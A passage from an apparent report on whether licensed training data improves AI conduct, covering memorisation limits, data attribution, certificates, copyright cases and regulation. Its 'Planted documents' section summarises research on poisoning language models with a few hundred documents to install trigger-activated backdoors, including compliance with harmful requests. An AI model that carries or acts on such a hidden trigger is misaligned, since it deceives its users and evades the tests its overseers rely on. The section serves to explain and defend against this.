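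The method failed on famous texts. The models largely recited 22 of the 10,672 test passages, all from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the United States Constitution. These works appeared all over the web in slightly different versions. The method uses the preceding 50 tokens to choose which tokens to leave unscored, so even a different line break can change which ones it leaves out. A model trained on several versions can therefore learn the whole passage.

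Nobody needs protection when a model recites Keats, but a popular living author could have the same problem, because fans quote favourite passages on many websites with different punctuation and spacing. The writers with the most reason to worry about copying may therefore get the least protection.

The experiment also does not show how much of the success is due to the Goldfish loss. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared repeated passages with unseen ones in the same model, but did not compare that model with an equally large one trained in the ordinary way. The passages were a tiny part of 15 trillion tokens, so dilution may also have contributed.

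The Goldfish loss works the same way on any text, whether or not the developer has a licence. A company could use it to train on pirated novels and truthfully say that its model rarely recites them. That would be an improvement in conduct, but it wouldn't answer a novelist who objects to the company taking the books without permission.

### Using a permitted-text model to limit copying

Permission has a more direct role in a method from He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*. They pair an ordinary model with one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Both calculate probabilities for the next token, and the software combines them:

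p(x) ∝ p_safe(x)^(λ/(1+λ)) × p_risky(x)^(1/(1+λ))

Here p_safe comes from the permitted-text model and p_risky from the ordinary one. A larger λ gives the permitted-text model more influence. The software sets a budget for how far the combined probabilities may depart from those of the permitted-text model, and raises λ when the budget is running out.

In a simplified case with only two possible next words, suppose the ordinary model gives the novel's actual word a 99% chance and the permitted-text model gives it 1%. With λ = 1, each word has a 50% chance. The chance of reproducing 50 such words in a row drops from about 61% to less than one in a thousand trillion.

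He et al. tested six pairs of models, and their tests included 16 novels still in copyright. At best, their method closed 75% of the gap in copying between the ordinary model and the permitted-text model, while the writing stayed nearly as fluent and accurate. Generation took about 1.1 times as long when they paired Llama 3.1 70B with a permitted-text model of 1.8 billion weights.

This is one of the few cases where permission filtering measurably improves a model's conduct. The permitted-text model is useful because it hasn't trained on the novels. A model trained on an unlicensed collection without them would do just as well, but filtering by permission is a practical way to exclude most copyrighted novels. The benefit is limited to copying, and a permitted-text model trained on old newspapers could still pull the output towards their prejudices.

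### Tracing an output to its sources

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the Holocaust never happened, and the developer wants to know which training documents led to that answer. The most reliable test is to remove a suspect document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. Retraining for every document is impractical, so researchers estimate the effect of removing each one.

Data attribution methods score each training example by its influence on a chosen output. Many build on influence functions, which estimate how much some measurement of the model, f, would change if the developer removed an example z:

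Δf ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

The measurement might be the probability of the Holocaust answer. The number of training examples is n, and ∇ℓ(z; θ) is the gradient of the loss on z. Training on z moves the weights in the direction opposite to this gradient to lower the loss. H is a table of second derivatives that shows how sharply the average loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. ∇f shows how a small change in the weights affects the measurement.

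To illustrate the calculation, suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and its output is θ. It learns from five documents with rudeness scores of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 8, and the loss on a document with score y is ½(θ − y)². Training sets θ to the average score, 2. Here ∇f and H both equal 1.

For the document that scores 8, the gradient of the loss is 2 − 8 = −6. The formula predicts that removing it would change the output by −6/5, from 2 to 0.8. The true output would be 0.5, the average of the other four documents. For the removal of a document that scores 0, the formula predicts a rise to 2.4, and the true figure is 2.5. The formula correctly identifies the rudest document as the most influential, but it underestimates both changes.

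This is much harder for a language model. With 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every practical method simplifies it or leaves it out. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers stop training language models before that point.

### How well attribution works

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares how well attribution methods choose useful training data, find unsafe examples, and find the examples behind a factual answer. It also tests simpler tools that don't estimate influence.

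For the safety test, researchers mixed fewer than 100 unsafe conversations into 10,000 harmless ones and trained models on the mixture. Each method then ranked the conversations, using separate examples of unsafe behaviour as a guide. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one about 0.01. In a harder version, the training data also included polite refusals of harmful requests, which resemble unsafe conversations but show safe behaviour.

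| Method | Kind | Score | Score with refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Similar activations, Llama 3.1 8B | Simple comparison | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Pythia 1B | Attribution | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| LESS, Llama 3.1 8B | Attribution | 0.627 | 0.372 |

LESS, which compares gradient directions, was among the better attribution methods. It did much worse than the two classifiers once the data included refusals, because it mistook refusals to help with a crime for answers that helped. Some classifiers also did badly, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored only 0.269 on the easier version. But a developer who only wants to remove unsafe text would generally do better with a good classifier, which works from the text itself.

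These scores overstate how well attribution works for tracing, because the researchers gave the methods labelled examples of unsafe answers. Someone investigating a harmful output usually has only that output. When the researchers used the model's own unsafe answers instead, LESS's score fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on one dataset and from 1.000 to 0.002 on another, which is no better than chance.

Attribution was better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues altered some training examples, for instance by replacing "Microsoft" with "Google", and tested how well different methods found the examples that had caused a model to repeat the false version. With the one-billion-parameter Llama model, the best attribution method returned 58% of the relevant examples in its top 50 results, compared with 24% for keyword search. But with the larger Llama model, comparing activations worked about as well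 as attribution.

### What a few unsafe examples do

The same experiments measured how much the unsafe conversations changed the models. GPT-4o rated the models' answers to harmful prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. On prompts from the ToxicChat dataset, Pythia 1B's answers got the worst rating 9.3% of the time after training on the mixture, compared with 4.7% after training only on the harmless conversations.

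The rate doubled, though the test was probably small. Both percentages are consistent with 30 prompts answered five times each, which would make the difference 7 answers out of 150. But unsafe examples made all three models worse on all three sets of prompts, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear.

On another set of prompts, Pythia gave the worst kind of answer 62% of the time without the unsafe examples in its training data and 74% of the time with them. Tracing the bad answers to those examples could therefore explain at most the 12-percentage-point increase. The rest presumably came from pretraining or from the lack of any training to refuse.

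Jiao and colleagues then removed the 30 examples each method ranked most unsafe and retrained the models. In all nine comparisons, removing LESS's choices left the models safer than removing WildGuard's, even though WildGuard was better on average at recognising unsafe text. Perhaps LESS picked the examples that had affected the model most. But the results were noisy. Removing WildGuard's choices raised Pythia's rate from 74% to 80% on one test, and it is hard to see why deleting unsafe examples would make a model less safe.

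Computing time also limits attribution. Scoring about 10,000 conversations with a model with 8 billion weights took at least eight hours on one processor. At that rate, scoring a billion documents would take at least 800,000 hours.

### Searching for matching text

OLMoTrace takes a more direct approach. It searches a model's training data for exact passages from its answer, and returns results quickly enough for a user to check them during a conversation. Barmina and colleagues built their own version to search thousands of outputs at once. It works as follows:

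1. At each position in the output, find the longest run of tokens that also appears in the training data.
2. Keep the runs with the most unusual wording, up to about one for every 20 tokens of output.
3. Retrieve up to ten training documents that contain each run.
4. Merge overlapping runs if the combined text also appears in the training data.

A match proves that the words are in the training data, but not that the model got them from the document the search returned. For long matches in Comma and its Danish descendant, the opening words typically occurred between 10 and 149 times in the Common Pile, and the search can't identify which copy influenced the model. Short matches are even weaker evidence, because the sentences that Barmina and colleagues used as prompts were not in the training data but still shared runs of about seven tokens with it.

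The search also misses paraphrases. If a model learned Holocaust denial from a hundred forum posts and repeated it in different words, OLMoTrace might find nothing, or only a harmless phrase such as "there is no evidence that".

| Approach | What a positive result means | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | The exact words are in the training data | Whether the model learned them from that document |
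| Data attribution | The document probably influenced the output | How much, or whether removing it would change the answer |
| Training again without the document | The output changes, allowing for chance differences between runs | Which of several similar documents would have had the same effect |

Text matching also requires the complete training data. The index for OLMo 3 takes up 52 terabytes and took at least 60,000 hours of processor time to build. OLMo 3's training data is public, although it is mostly web text and many of its documents have no open licence.

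### Planted documents

The strongest safety reason to know where training data came from is that someone may have deliberately added harmful documents to it. Developers collect text from websites that anyone can edit, so an attacker can write pages that teach a model to behave differently when its input contains a particular phrase. Security researchers call this attack poisoning and the hidden behaviour a backdoor.

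In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted documents in the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

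A few hundred planted documents were enough for the attack to succeed at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, the planted text made up less than a thousandth of one percent of the training data. In a separate post-training experiment, the researchers taught a model to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the data.

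This differs from the *Hubble* results, in which adding more text made memorisation less likely, but the tasks were also different. To reproduce a password, a model has to retain one exact string, whereas the planted documents all taught the same simple habit, and no other text contradicted it. A developer can therefore add text to make a model less likely to memorise a stray phone number, but can't count on this to stop an attacker.

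Anthropic, which took part in the research, cautions that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more dangerous behaviour. Earlier work found it harder to make a model write insecure code or bypass its safeguards than to make it produce gibberish. In one of the experiments, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data.

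Tests of a model's conduct can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. Tracing helps only after somebody finds a bad output, but records of the training data are useful earlier. A developer who knows which site supplied each document and when the page last changed can look for sudden additions from unfamiliar accounts, leave out sources that strangers can edit, and remove everything from a source that turns out to be hostile.

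A permission filter gives little protection here, because an attacker who wants a document in the training data can put an open licence on it. Contracts with known publishers may help, since fewer people can alter the material. But a developer could get much the same protection by copying a newspaper's archive directly from the newspaper's own site without a licence, and would get less from using a public-domain novel that an anonymous user recently uploaded.

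## What certificates, companies and laws count as responsible

Most customers can't inspect a model's training data or test its output carefully, so they rely on what developers and certifiers tell them. Individual certificates and product claims show how those organisations define responsibility, but not how often models trained on licensed data produce harmful output.

### The Fairly Trained certificate

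Fairly Trained, a non-profit, began certifying generative AI in January 2024. Its founder, Ed Newton-Rex, told Scientific American in *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright* that applicants answer written questions. Fairly Trained reviews the answers itself and may ask for more information. Companies pay $150 to $500 to apply and then $500 to $6,000 a year, depending on their revenue, and must renew annually. These fees are too small to give the certifier much reason to pass a doubtful applicant, or to pay for a thorough audit of a large collection of training data.

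Fairly Trained's certification process does not test a model's output, and the organization mentions no outside inspection of the training files. In its *FAQs*, it says it expects certified companies to report any change that would disqualify them, and it can withdraw a certificate if new information emerges. An applicant who lied convincingly would probably keep the certificate until an employee or a lawsuit exposed the lie.

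Fairly Trained does not certify models that rely on fair use, even if a court would find the training lawful. It also requires any model that generated synthetic training data to meet the same standard. The chat version of talkie would fail this second requirement because its makers trained it partly on conversations with Claude.

Many products combine several models trained on different data. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* gives the example of an image generator with three parts, one of which processes the user's words. A company can have one part certified, but must tell users which parts the certificate covers.

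Other people sometimes claim more for the certificate than Fairly Trained does. An executive at Universal Music Group welcomed it as a way to find "responsible generative AI tools". When Fairly Trained certified KL3M, the first large language model to receive the certificate, Music Business Worldwide's *Non-profit Fairly Trained certifies an AI large language model* described the model as "free of copyright infringement". A review of how a company obtained its data can't establish that, because a user might still get the model to produce something that infringes.

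### Assessments of conduct

Fairwork, a project at the Oxford Internet Institute, certifies how AI companies treat the workers in their supply chains. According to Fairwork's *Certification Pathways*, a company is first assessed and agrees on a plan, then fixes problems with Fairwork's help. It must have a follow-up audit one or two years later. The process includes interviews. According to Fairwork's *Certification FAQs*, the audit reports stay confidential unless the company publishes them.

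This check is more demanding than a written application, and a certified company may well treat its data workers better. But the certificate covers the company's conduct as a buyer of labour, so a certified company's model could still help a stalker.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring what models do. Its reviewers grade companies whether or not they apply. They ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of evaluations and worked with outside testers. They gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. They also counted the industry's move into military work as an emerging risk, which a test of refusals would not measure. A grade for a whole company is useful to an investor or a regulator, but a school choosing a chatbot still needs results for the particular model.

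### Four product claims

Adobe Firefly, Jen, Marey and KL3M have all been promoted on the basis of their training data. Firefly generates images, Jen generates music, Marey generates video, and KL3M is a family of language models from 273 Ventures.

| Product | Claim about the data | Public evidence | Claim about harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly | Licensed or out of copyright | Adobe's terms, and a legal guarantee for some customers | Safeguards at several stages, and a design meant to avoid harmful bias |
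| Jen | "Ethically-trained" | Fairly Trained certified its audio models | None in the certifier's announcement |
| Marey | Only licensed footage | Mainly the company's own statements | The company has promised to block sexual content and videos of named people |
| KL3M | "Clean" | Fairly Trained certificate, and outside researchers have trained models on a KL3M collection | None in the certifier's announcement or listing |

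Jen's chief executive, Shara Senderoff, links ethical training to making models "trusted and widely adopted". The certificate supports the claim that Jen was trained ethically. It doesn't show whether listeners should trust Jen not to copy a melody, because nobody tested that for the certificate.

Moonvalley, the start-up behind Marey, sells to film-makers, who have good reason to want a clear answer about rights before they use a shot. Its promise to block videos of named people needs separate evidence, because a user could try to describe a politician without naming them.

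KL3M appears on Fairly Trained's list of certified models as "Clean foundation models for enterprise use". For a language model, "clean" could mean free of legal problems or free of obscenity, but the certificate covers only the first.

Adobe has published the most detail. On its page about Firefly, Adobe says that it doesn't collect training material from the web and that it pays contributors to Adobe Stock, its library of licensed images. It calls Firefly "commercially safe", which it defines in its *Firefly Legal FAQs* (2024) as designed to reduce the risk of copyright or brand infringement "or other unintended harmful outputs". As support, it cites the licensed data and an indemnity (a promise to defend customers in court and pay damages), but neither would stop Firefly from producing a racist picture.

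In another FAQ, Adobe similarly starts with the training data when explaining how it ensures that people create images responsibly. Adobe's page for businesses is clearer because it lists "responsible training" separately from the claim that Firefly avoids bias by gender, age and skin tone, so a reader can ask for evidence of each.

In *Commercially safe creative AI*, Adobe says it trains only on permitted content "to prevent" the model from creating infringing images. The causal claim is plausible here, because a model can't memorise a photograph that was never in its training data. But Adobe also screens prompts and outputs, so it evidently doesn't expect the licences to be enough. For example, a user might still get an infringing image by describing a famous cartoon character in detail.

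Adobe's indemnity for Firefly images is better evidence than a slogan because it could cost Adobe money. It covers claims that an image infringes someone's copyright, patent, trademark, publicity rights or privacy, but not claims that arise from the customer's edits or the context in which the customer uses the image. An advertising agency that retouched a Firefly portrait until it resembled an actor could therefore lose the protection. The indemnity also doesn't measure how often Firefly produces harmful images.

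### The AI-generated images in Firefly's training data

In April 2024, Bloomberg reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on images made by other companies' AI systems. Adobe had often contrasted Firefly with Midjourney, a rival whose makers scraped images from the web, but had never made clear in its publicity that it trained Firefly on images from such rivals (*Adobe's 'Ethical' AI Firefly Used Rivals' AI Images for Training*, Bloomberg Government, 2024).

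The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated* reports that about 5% of the generator's training images were AI-generated. People had made them with Midjourney and other tools and uploaded them to Adobe Stock, whose contributor agreement gave Adobe the right to use them. Adobe said it moderates everything uploaded to Stock to keep out copyrighted material, trademarks and artists' names.

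Adobe's statement that it used licensed images was accurate in a narrow sense. A painter who chose Firefly to avoid supporting scraping could still feel deceived, because Firefly learned partly from images made by Midjourney, which was trained on scraped paintings. Fairly Trained's rule on synthetic data seems to exclude a model trained this way. Midjourney's terms also forbade people to train AI on its images, and Adobe imposes the same restriction on Firefly's images.

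In *Adobe's 'Ethical' Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024), the Berkman Klein Center quotes the law professor Rebecca Tushnet, who thought that training on the images probably didn't make Firefly less commercially safe but did undermine the idea that it was unlike its competitors. Both points seem right, because the report weakened Adobe's claim about the provenance of its training data without showing that Firefly's output was any worse.

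The claim now also covers less of the Firefly app, because in November 2026 Adobe added models from OpenAI, ByteDance, Kling and others. Creative Bloq's *Adobe Firefly was supposed to be the safe AI option* points out that Adobe's assurances about its own models don't extend to the added models, and that its documentation explains this more clearly than the screen where people generate images.

### Why a licence is hard to verify

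Suppose a photographer posts a picture on her website. A stranger copies it, uploads it to a stock library and ticks a box saying he owns it. The library licenses it to a developer, who files the contract and trains on the picture. Every document in the developer's records is genuine, but the photographer never agreed to anything. Kandpal and colleagues call this practice licence laundering.

A certifier who reads only the contract would miss the problem. They would also have to search for earlier copies of the picture and work out who took it. Adobe has faced complaints of this kind about its Stock image service. Creative Bloq reports that people uploaded AI versions of other artists' work and that Adobe took action.

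A licence on a collection creates a similar problem on a larger scale. In December 2025, the author Elizabeth Lyon sued Adobe over SlimLM, a set of small language models for working with documents. She alleges that Adobe trained on pirated books by using SlimPajama, a training collection published by Cerebras and derived from an earlier one called RedPajama, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Complaint in Lyon v. Adobe* (2025). Adobe says it used SlimPajama, which it describes as an open-source dataset, according to TechRadar's *Adobe faces class action lawsuit after allegedly misusing authors work*. A second author, Arthur Kleiner, filed a similar suit in February 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Adobe Hit With Copyright Suit Over Training AI on Pirated Books* (2026).

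These are allegations, and they concern SlimLM, not Firefly. But an open licence on a collection wouldn't cover a pirated novel inside it. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, predicts that the next wave of lawsuits will examine where data came from at each step in the supply chain.

Text written by other models extends that chain, because a reviewer verifying it under Fairly Trained's rule needs to know what the other model trained on, and possibly what a third model contributed to that one. Much AI-written text also carries no label, so a developer who collects openly licensed blog posts from 2026 will probably include some that a chatbot wrote.

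Testing a finished model is a limited way to check what it was trained on. If the model recites a long, distinctive passage from a novel that the developer claims to have excluded, the claim is probably false. But the novel may still have been in the training data even if the model recites none of it, since Cooper and colleagues found that most models hadn't memorised most of the books they tested.

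An auditor with access to the data could check a random sample. After n documents with no violation, a rough 95% upper limit on the share of violations is:

3 / n

If an auditor traced 300 documents to their owners and found nothing wrong, the upper limit on the share used without permission would be 1%. In a collection of a billion documents, that could still mean up to ten million used without permission. Tracing 30,000 documents would lower the figure to 100,000 but take a hundred times as much work. A developer who tells buyers that an auditor found no violations in a sample of a given size is making a more modest and much more believable claim than "fully licensed".

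### Anthropic and the pirated books

Anthropic, known mainly for its work on models' behaviour, obtained many of its books illegally. *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the company downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it sent publishers one or two emails about licences and let the conversations lapse. It then bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

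Judge William Alsup considered each use separately. He held that training Claude on the books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative". Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since Anthropic had only replaced each paper copy with a digital one. But keeping pirated copies in a permanent, general-purpose library was not fair use, even though Anthropic planned to use some of them for training.

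Training on a book can be legal without the author's consent. The court approved Anthropic's use of the books it had bought, but nobody asked the authors. Many were second-hand copies, whose sale normally earns an author nothing. Fairly Trained would not certify a model trained on these books without a licence.

The parties settled before a trial over the pirated copies. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Authors and publishers have claimed about 91% of the books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Some authors had objected that the sum was too small, and others left the settlement and are still suing, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

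Claude's conduct did matter to the ruling in one respect. The authors didn't allege that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, and the court noted that Anthropic ran filters between the model and the public. Other plaintiffs do allege this. The owners of rights in 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley sued Anthropic for nearly $50 million. Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says* reports that they object both to training on the lyrics and to what Claude produces.

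For most other harms, such as help with making a nerve agent, the piracy makes no difference.

### The dispute over Anthropic's safety

Anthropic's reputation for safety is also contested. In November 2026, just before the company went public, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI, despite warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

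The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed the statement. Earlier that year, its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* had reported that Anthropic had removed one of its core safety commitments, which gives some support to the statement's charge that the company weakened its pledges. The signatories include Nobel and Turing prize winners and, according to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), Beff Jezos, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. People with such different views may have signed for different reasons. A few signatories have founded AI companies, though most of the academics have no obvious commercial interest.

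The statement criticises Anthropic's strategy and politics but doesn't cite any test of Claude. A model could refuse every request in a set of dangerous prompts while its developer made reckless decisions about the next model, and a company's good intentions wouldn't prove that its current model refuses anything. A buyer who wants to know how Claude behaves should ask for tests of Claude, while a regulator worried about self-improving AI needs to look at what the company does internally.

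### How the law separates data from conduct

The European Union and California both regulate training data and dangerous conduct, but they do so through separate duties.

| | Duties about data | Duties about dangerous conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for following copyright law, including opt-outs, and to publish a summary of the training content. | For models with "systemic risk", the Act also requires testing that includes simulated attacks, steps to reduce serious risks, reports of serious incidents and good security. |
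| **California** | AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information and whether the developer bought or licensed them. | SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. Developers of frontier models must also report on new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents. |

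The European duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Both Californian laws took effect on 1 January 2026.

Neither set of data rules requires consent. A company could comply with AB 2013 by accurately disclosing that its data included copyrighted books it had no licence to use, although copying them might still violate copyright law. The EU goes further only by requiring developers to respect opt-outs.

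The summaries also aren't detailed enough to verify most claims. In the Commission's template, large developers list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by amount of content. A national newspaper could probably find its domain on the list, but the owner of a small blog might not find theirs even if it was scraped.

The duties about dangerous conduct depend largely on the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and SB 53 starts at 10²⁶. A common estimate of the total is:

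operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

For the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴. That is below the European threshold, so the presumption wouldn't apply, although the data duties would. If its developers had trained it on twice as much text, it would have crossed the threshold, even if they had licensed every page.

The conduct rules also have gaps. Training computation is a rough guide to danger, and a small model trained on virology papers might deserve more attention than a large one trained on television scripts. The EU can partly address this by designating a model below its computation threshold as a systemic risk. SB 53 sets no minimum score on any safety test and leaves each large developer to write its own plan.

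The EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act, has separate chapters on copyright and on safety. Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. A year later, the Future of Life Institute gave both companies failing grades for safety and ranked Mistral last.

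## Whether claims about data crowd out work on behaviour

A school that sees a chatbot labelled "ethically trained" may not think to ask whether anyone has tested how the chatbot answers teenagers' questions about self-harm. If many buyers do the same, a truthful claim about training data could make AI products more dangerous, because developers would have less reason to test them. Developers, funders and lawmakers might also let work on data replace work on models' behaviour.

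These are four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. None is graded "supported" in the table. "Unsupported" means relevant evidence exists but doesn't show the effect, and "untested" means nobody seems to have collected the evidence needed to test the claim.

| Claim | Evidence that would confirm it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers infer safe conduct from clean data. | People who learn only that a model's data were licensed expect fewer harmful answers, or are less likely to look at its safety results. | Untested |
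| Developers spend on licences instead of safety tests. | When a company spends more on licences, it cuts safety testing by more than it cuts other work. | Unsupported |
| Researchers and funders shift effort from conduct to data. | Grants and staff move from one to the other while the total stays about the same. | Untested |
| Lawmakers regulate data and leave conduct alone. | A legislature passes rules on data and drops rules on conduct because it thinks the first are enough. | Unsupported |

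### Buyers and labels

The claim about buyers relies on a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality carries over to another, as when a shopper assumes an organic biscuit has fewer calories. *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023) reports an early experiment on whether information about training data affects trust in a system.

They showed 430 people a website that supposedly used AI to recognise emotions in photographs of faces. Each participant saw a sample of the training photographs, tagged with emotions such as "happy" or "sad". For about half the participants all the tags were right, and for the rest half the tags were wrong. Some participants then saw the system classify two white and two Black faces, getting either all four right or only the white faces. The others saw no results.

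Correct tags raised people's rating of the data's credibility by 3.15 points on a seven-point scale. To estimate how far this increased trust in the system, Chen and Sundar multiplied two numbers:

indirect effect = a × b

Here a is the effect of correct tags on the credibility rating, and b is the rise in trust that went with each extra point of credibility. For willingness to follow the system's advice, a was 3.15 and b was 0.63, so the indirect effect (a × b) was about 2 points. The table gives the indirect effects, in points, for participants who had watched a crowd worker tag the photographs.

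| What the system did | Belief that it is competent | Emotional trust | Willingness to follow its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No results shown | 1.35 | 1.60 | 2.32 |
| Got all four faces right | 0.66 | 1.29 | 1.78 |
| Got only the white faces right | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.39 |

Once people had seen the system fail on Black faces, good data no longer made them think it was competent, but it still made them more willing to follow the system's advice. The paper's abstract mentions only that the gain in trust disappeared when the system was biased, which is true of the first column but not of the other two. The last column is troubling for anyone worried that claims about data crowd out work on behaviour.

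The estimate has a weakness, because the researchers randomly assigned the tags but not people's opinions of them. Someone who trusts technology in general might rate both the data and the system highly, which would inflate b.

A bigger problem for the claim about buyers is that correct tags are a good reason to expect an accurate system, since a classifier trained on photographs with half the tags wrong would probably be worse. Licensed training data gives no comparable reason to expect a chatbot to refuse to help a poisoner, so the experiment can't show whether people would wrongly expect it to.

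The same goes for *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people. Participants who saw signs of racial diversity in the training data, or among its labellers, tended to expect fairer treatment from the system and to trust it more. They were inferring conduct from data, and the inference was fairly sensible, since a system trained on varied faces probably works better on varied faces.

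People also often miss bias in training data. Chen, Sundar and Eunchae Jang ran three experiments with 769 people for *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025). In one, nearly all the happy faces in the training data were white and nearly all the sad ones were Black. Most participants noticed no bias until they saw the system make biased mistakes, though Black participants were more likely to notice, especially when the unhappy faces were Black. "Bias in performance is very, very persuasive," Chen said in Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*.

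People who try a product before buying it are therefore less likely to be strongly swayed by good training data. But a school or hospital often chooses from a brochure without seeing results, and good data had its largest effect on trust among participants who saw none. A certificate is also easier to grasp than a pattern across dozens of photographs.

In the three studies in *Beyond Black Boxes*, a "Trustworthy AI" certification label made people trust a system more and want to use it more. That label is a general endorsement, but buyers may treat a narrow label about data the same way. If they trust a label because professionals approved it, they may never ask what was approved. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews about AI labels in which one person thought a label would help "because it's approved by professionals".

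In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) built a chatbot on Apertus to answer questions about Swiss ballot initiatives, then asked 205 people to donate their anonymised conversations for training. Some participants first saw a "data nutrition label", a graphic summary of the data's origin and safeguards. The label made no detectable difference, and 91.7% of all participants donated.

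Wildemann and Ambach report strong statistical evidence that the label had no effect, but so many people were willing to donate anyway that it could have raised willingness only slightly. They also measured willingness to give data to a public project, whereas a buyer decides whether to rely on a product.

Buyers can also prefer licensed models without misunderstanding anything. The marketing professor David Schweidel told Emory University's *AI Art* he was surprised that people would pay more for a product if they knew the artist would be compensated. *Generative AI and Artists* (2024) discusses compensating artists and training on restricted data, such as a company's own, as two promising answers to the dispute over training data. A customer who pays extra so that an illustrator gets a royalty may have no view about the model's safety, so sales of licensed models are poor evidence of a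 halo.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a licence or consent label makes people expect safer output. Researchers could easily run one by describing the same chatbot to everyone, telling a random half that its training text was fully licensed, and asking all of them how likely it is to insult a user or explain how to make a poison. They could also offer a link to the safety results and count how many people open it. They would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50% in the share who open the link.

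### What developers spend and disclose

A direct test of the claim about developers would compare what they spend on licences with what they spend on safety tests, but companies rarely publish either figure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose each of 100 items about their main model. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed what their model cost to build.

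IBM put the cost of one Granite model at $10 million. It spent $4 million on processing data and $2 million each on searching for good training settings, the final pretraining run and post-training. The company Writer reported a total of $7 million to $8 million, most of it for computing. Neither company gave a separate figure for licences or safety tests. IBM was the only company to name its sources of licensed data, although journalists have reported licensing deals by others.

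Disclosure is a poor proxy for spending, but it can show whether companies that disclose a lot about their data disclose little about harm. The table gives the percentage of items each company disclosed on three of the index's topics.

| Company | How it acquired its data | Risks | Measures against risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 60% | 60% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% | 40% |
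| Google | 33% | 20% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 17% | 40% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 60% | 80% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three companies that were most open about acquiring data were also above average on risks. Across all 13 companies, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.74, whereas a strong trade-off would have made it negative. The correlation drops to 0.57 without IBM, and with so few companies the true figure could be close to zero.

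Some of the relationship probably reflects how much effort a company puts into disclosure in general. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own reports for the index. A company with a diligent reporting team could score well in every category while spending too little on tests.

Disclosure about data also does not appear to be replacing disclosure about harm over time. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the same research, the average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. The researchers had made several items harder, so the drop in scores exaggerates the change. But training data remained one of the subjects companies were most secretive about. On average, companies disclosed 31% of the items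 on acquiring data and 32% of those on risks.

Wan and colleagues think lawsuits help to explain why companies are silent on both subjects. Copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data, and a published list of a model's risks could help an injured customer sue. Disputes over permission might therefore harm safety work even without taking money from it. When a company hides its training data from authors' lawyers, researchers also cannot check whether it filtered out weapons research.

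### Harm tests by makers of permitted-text models

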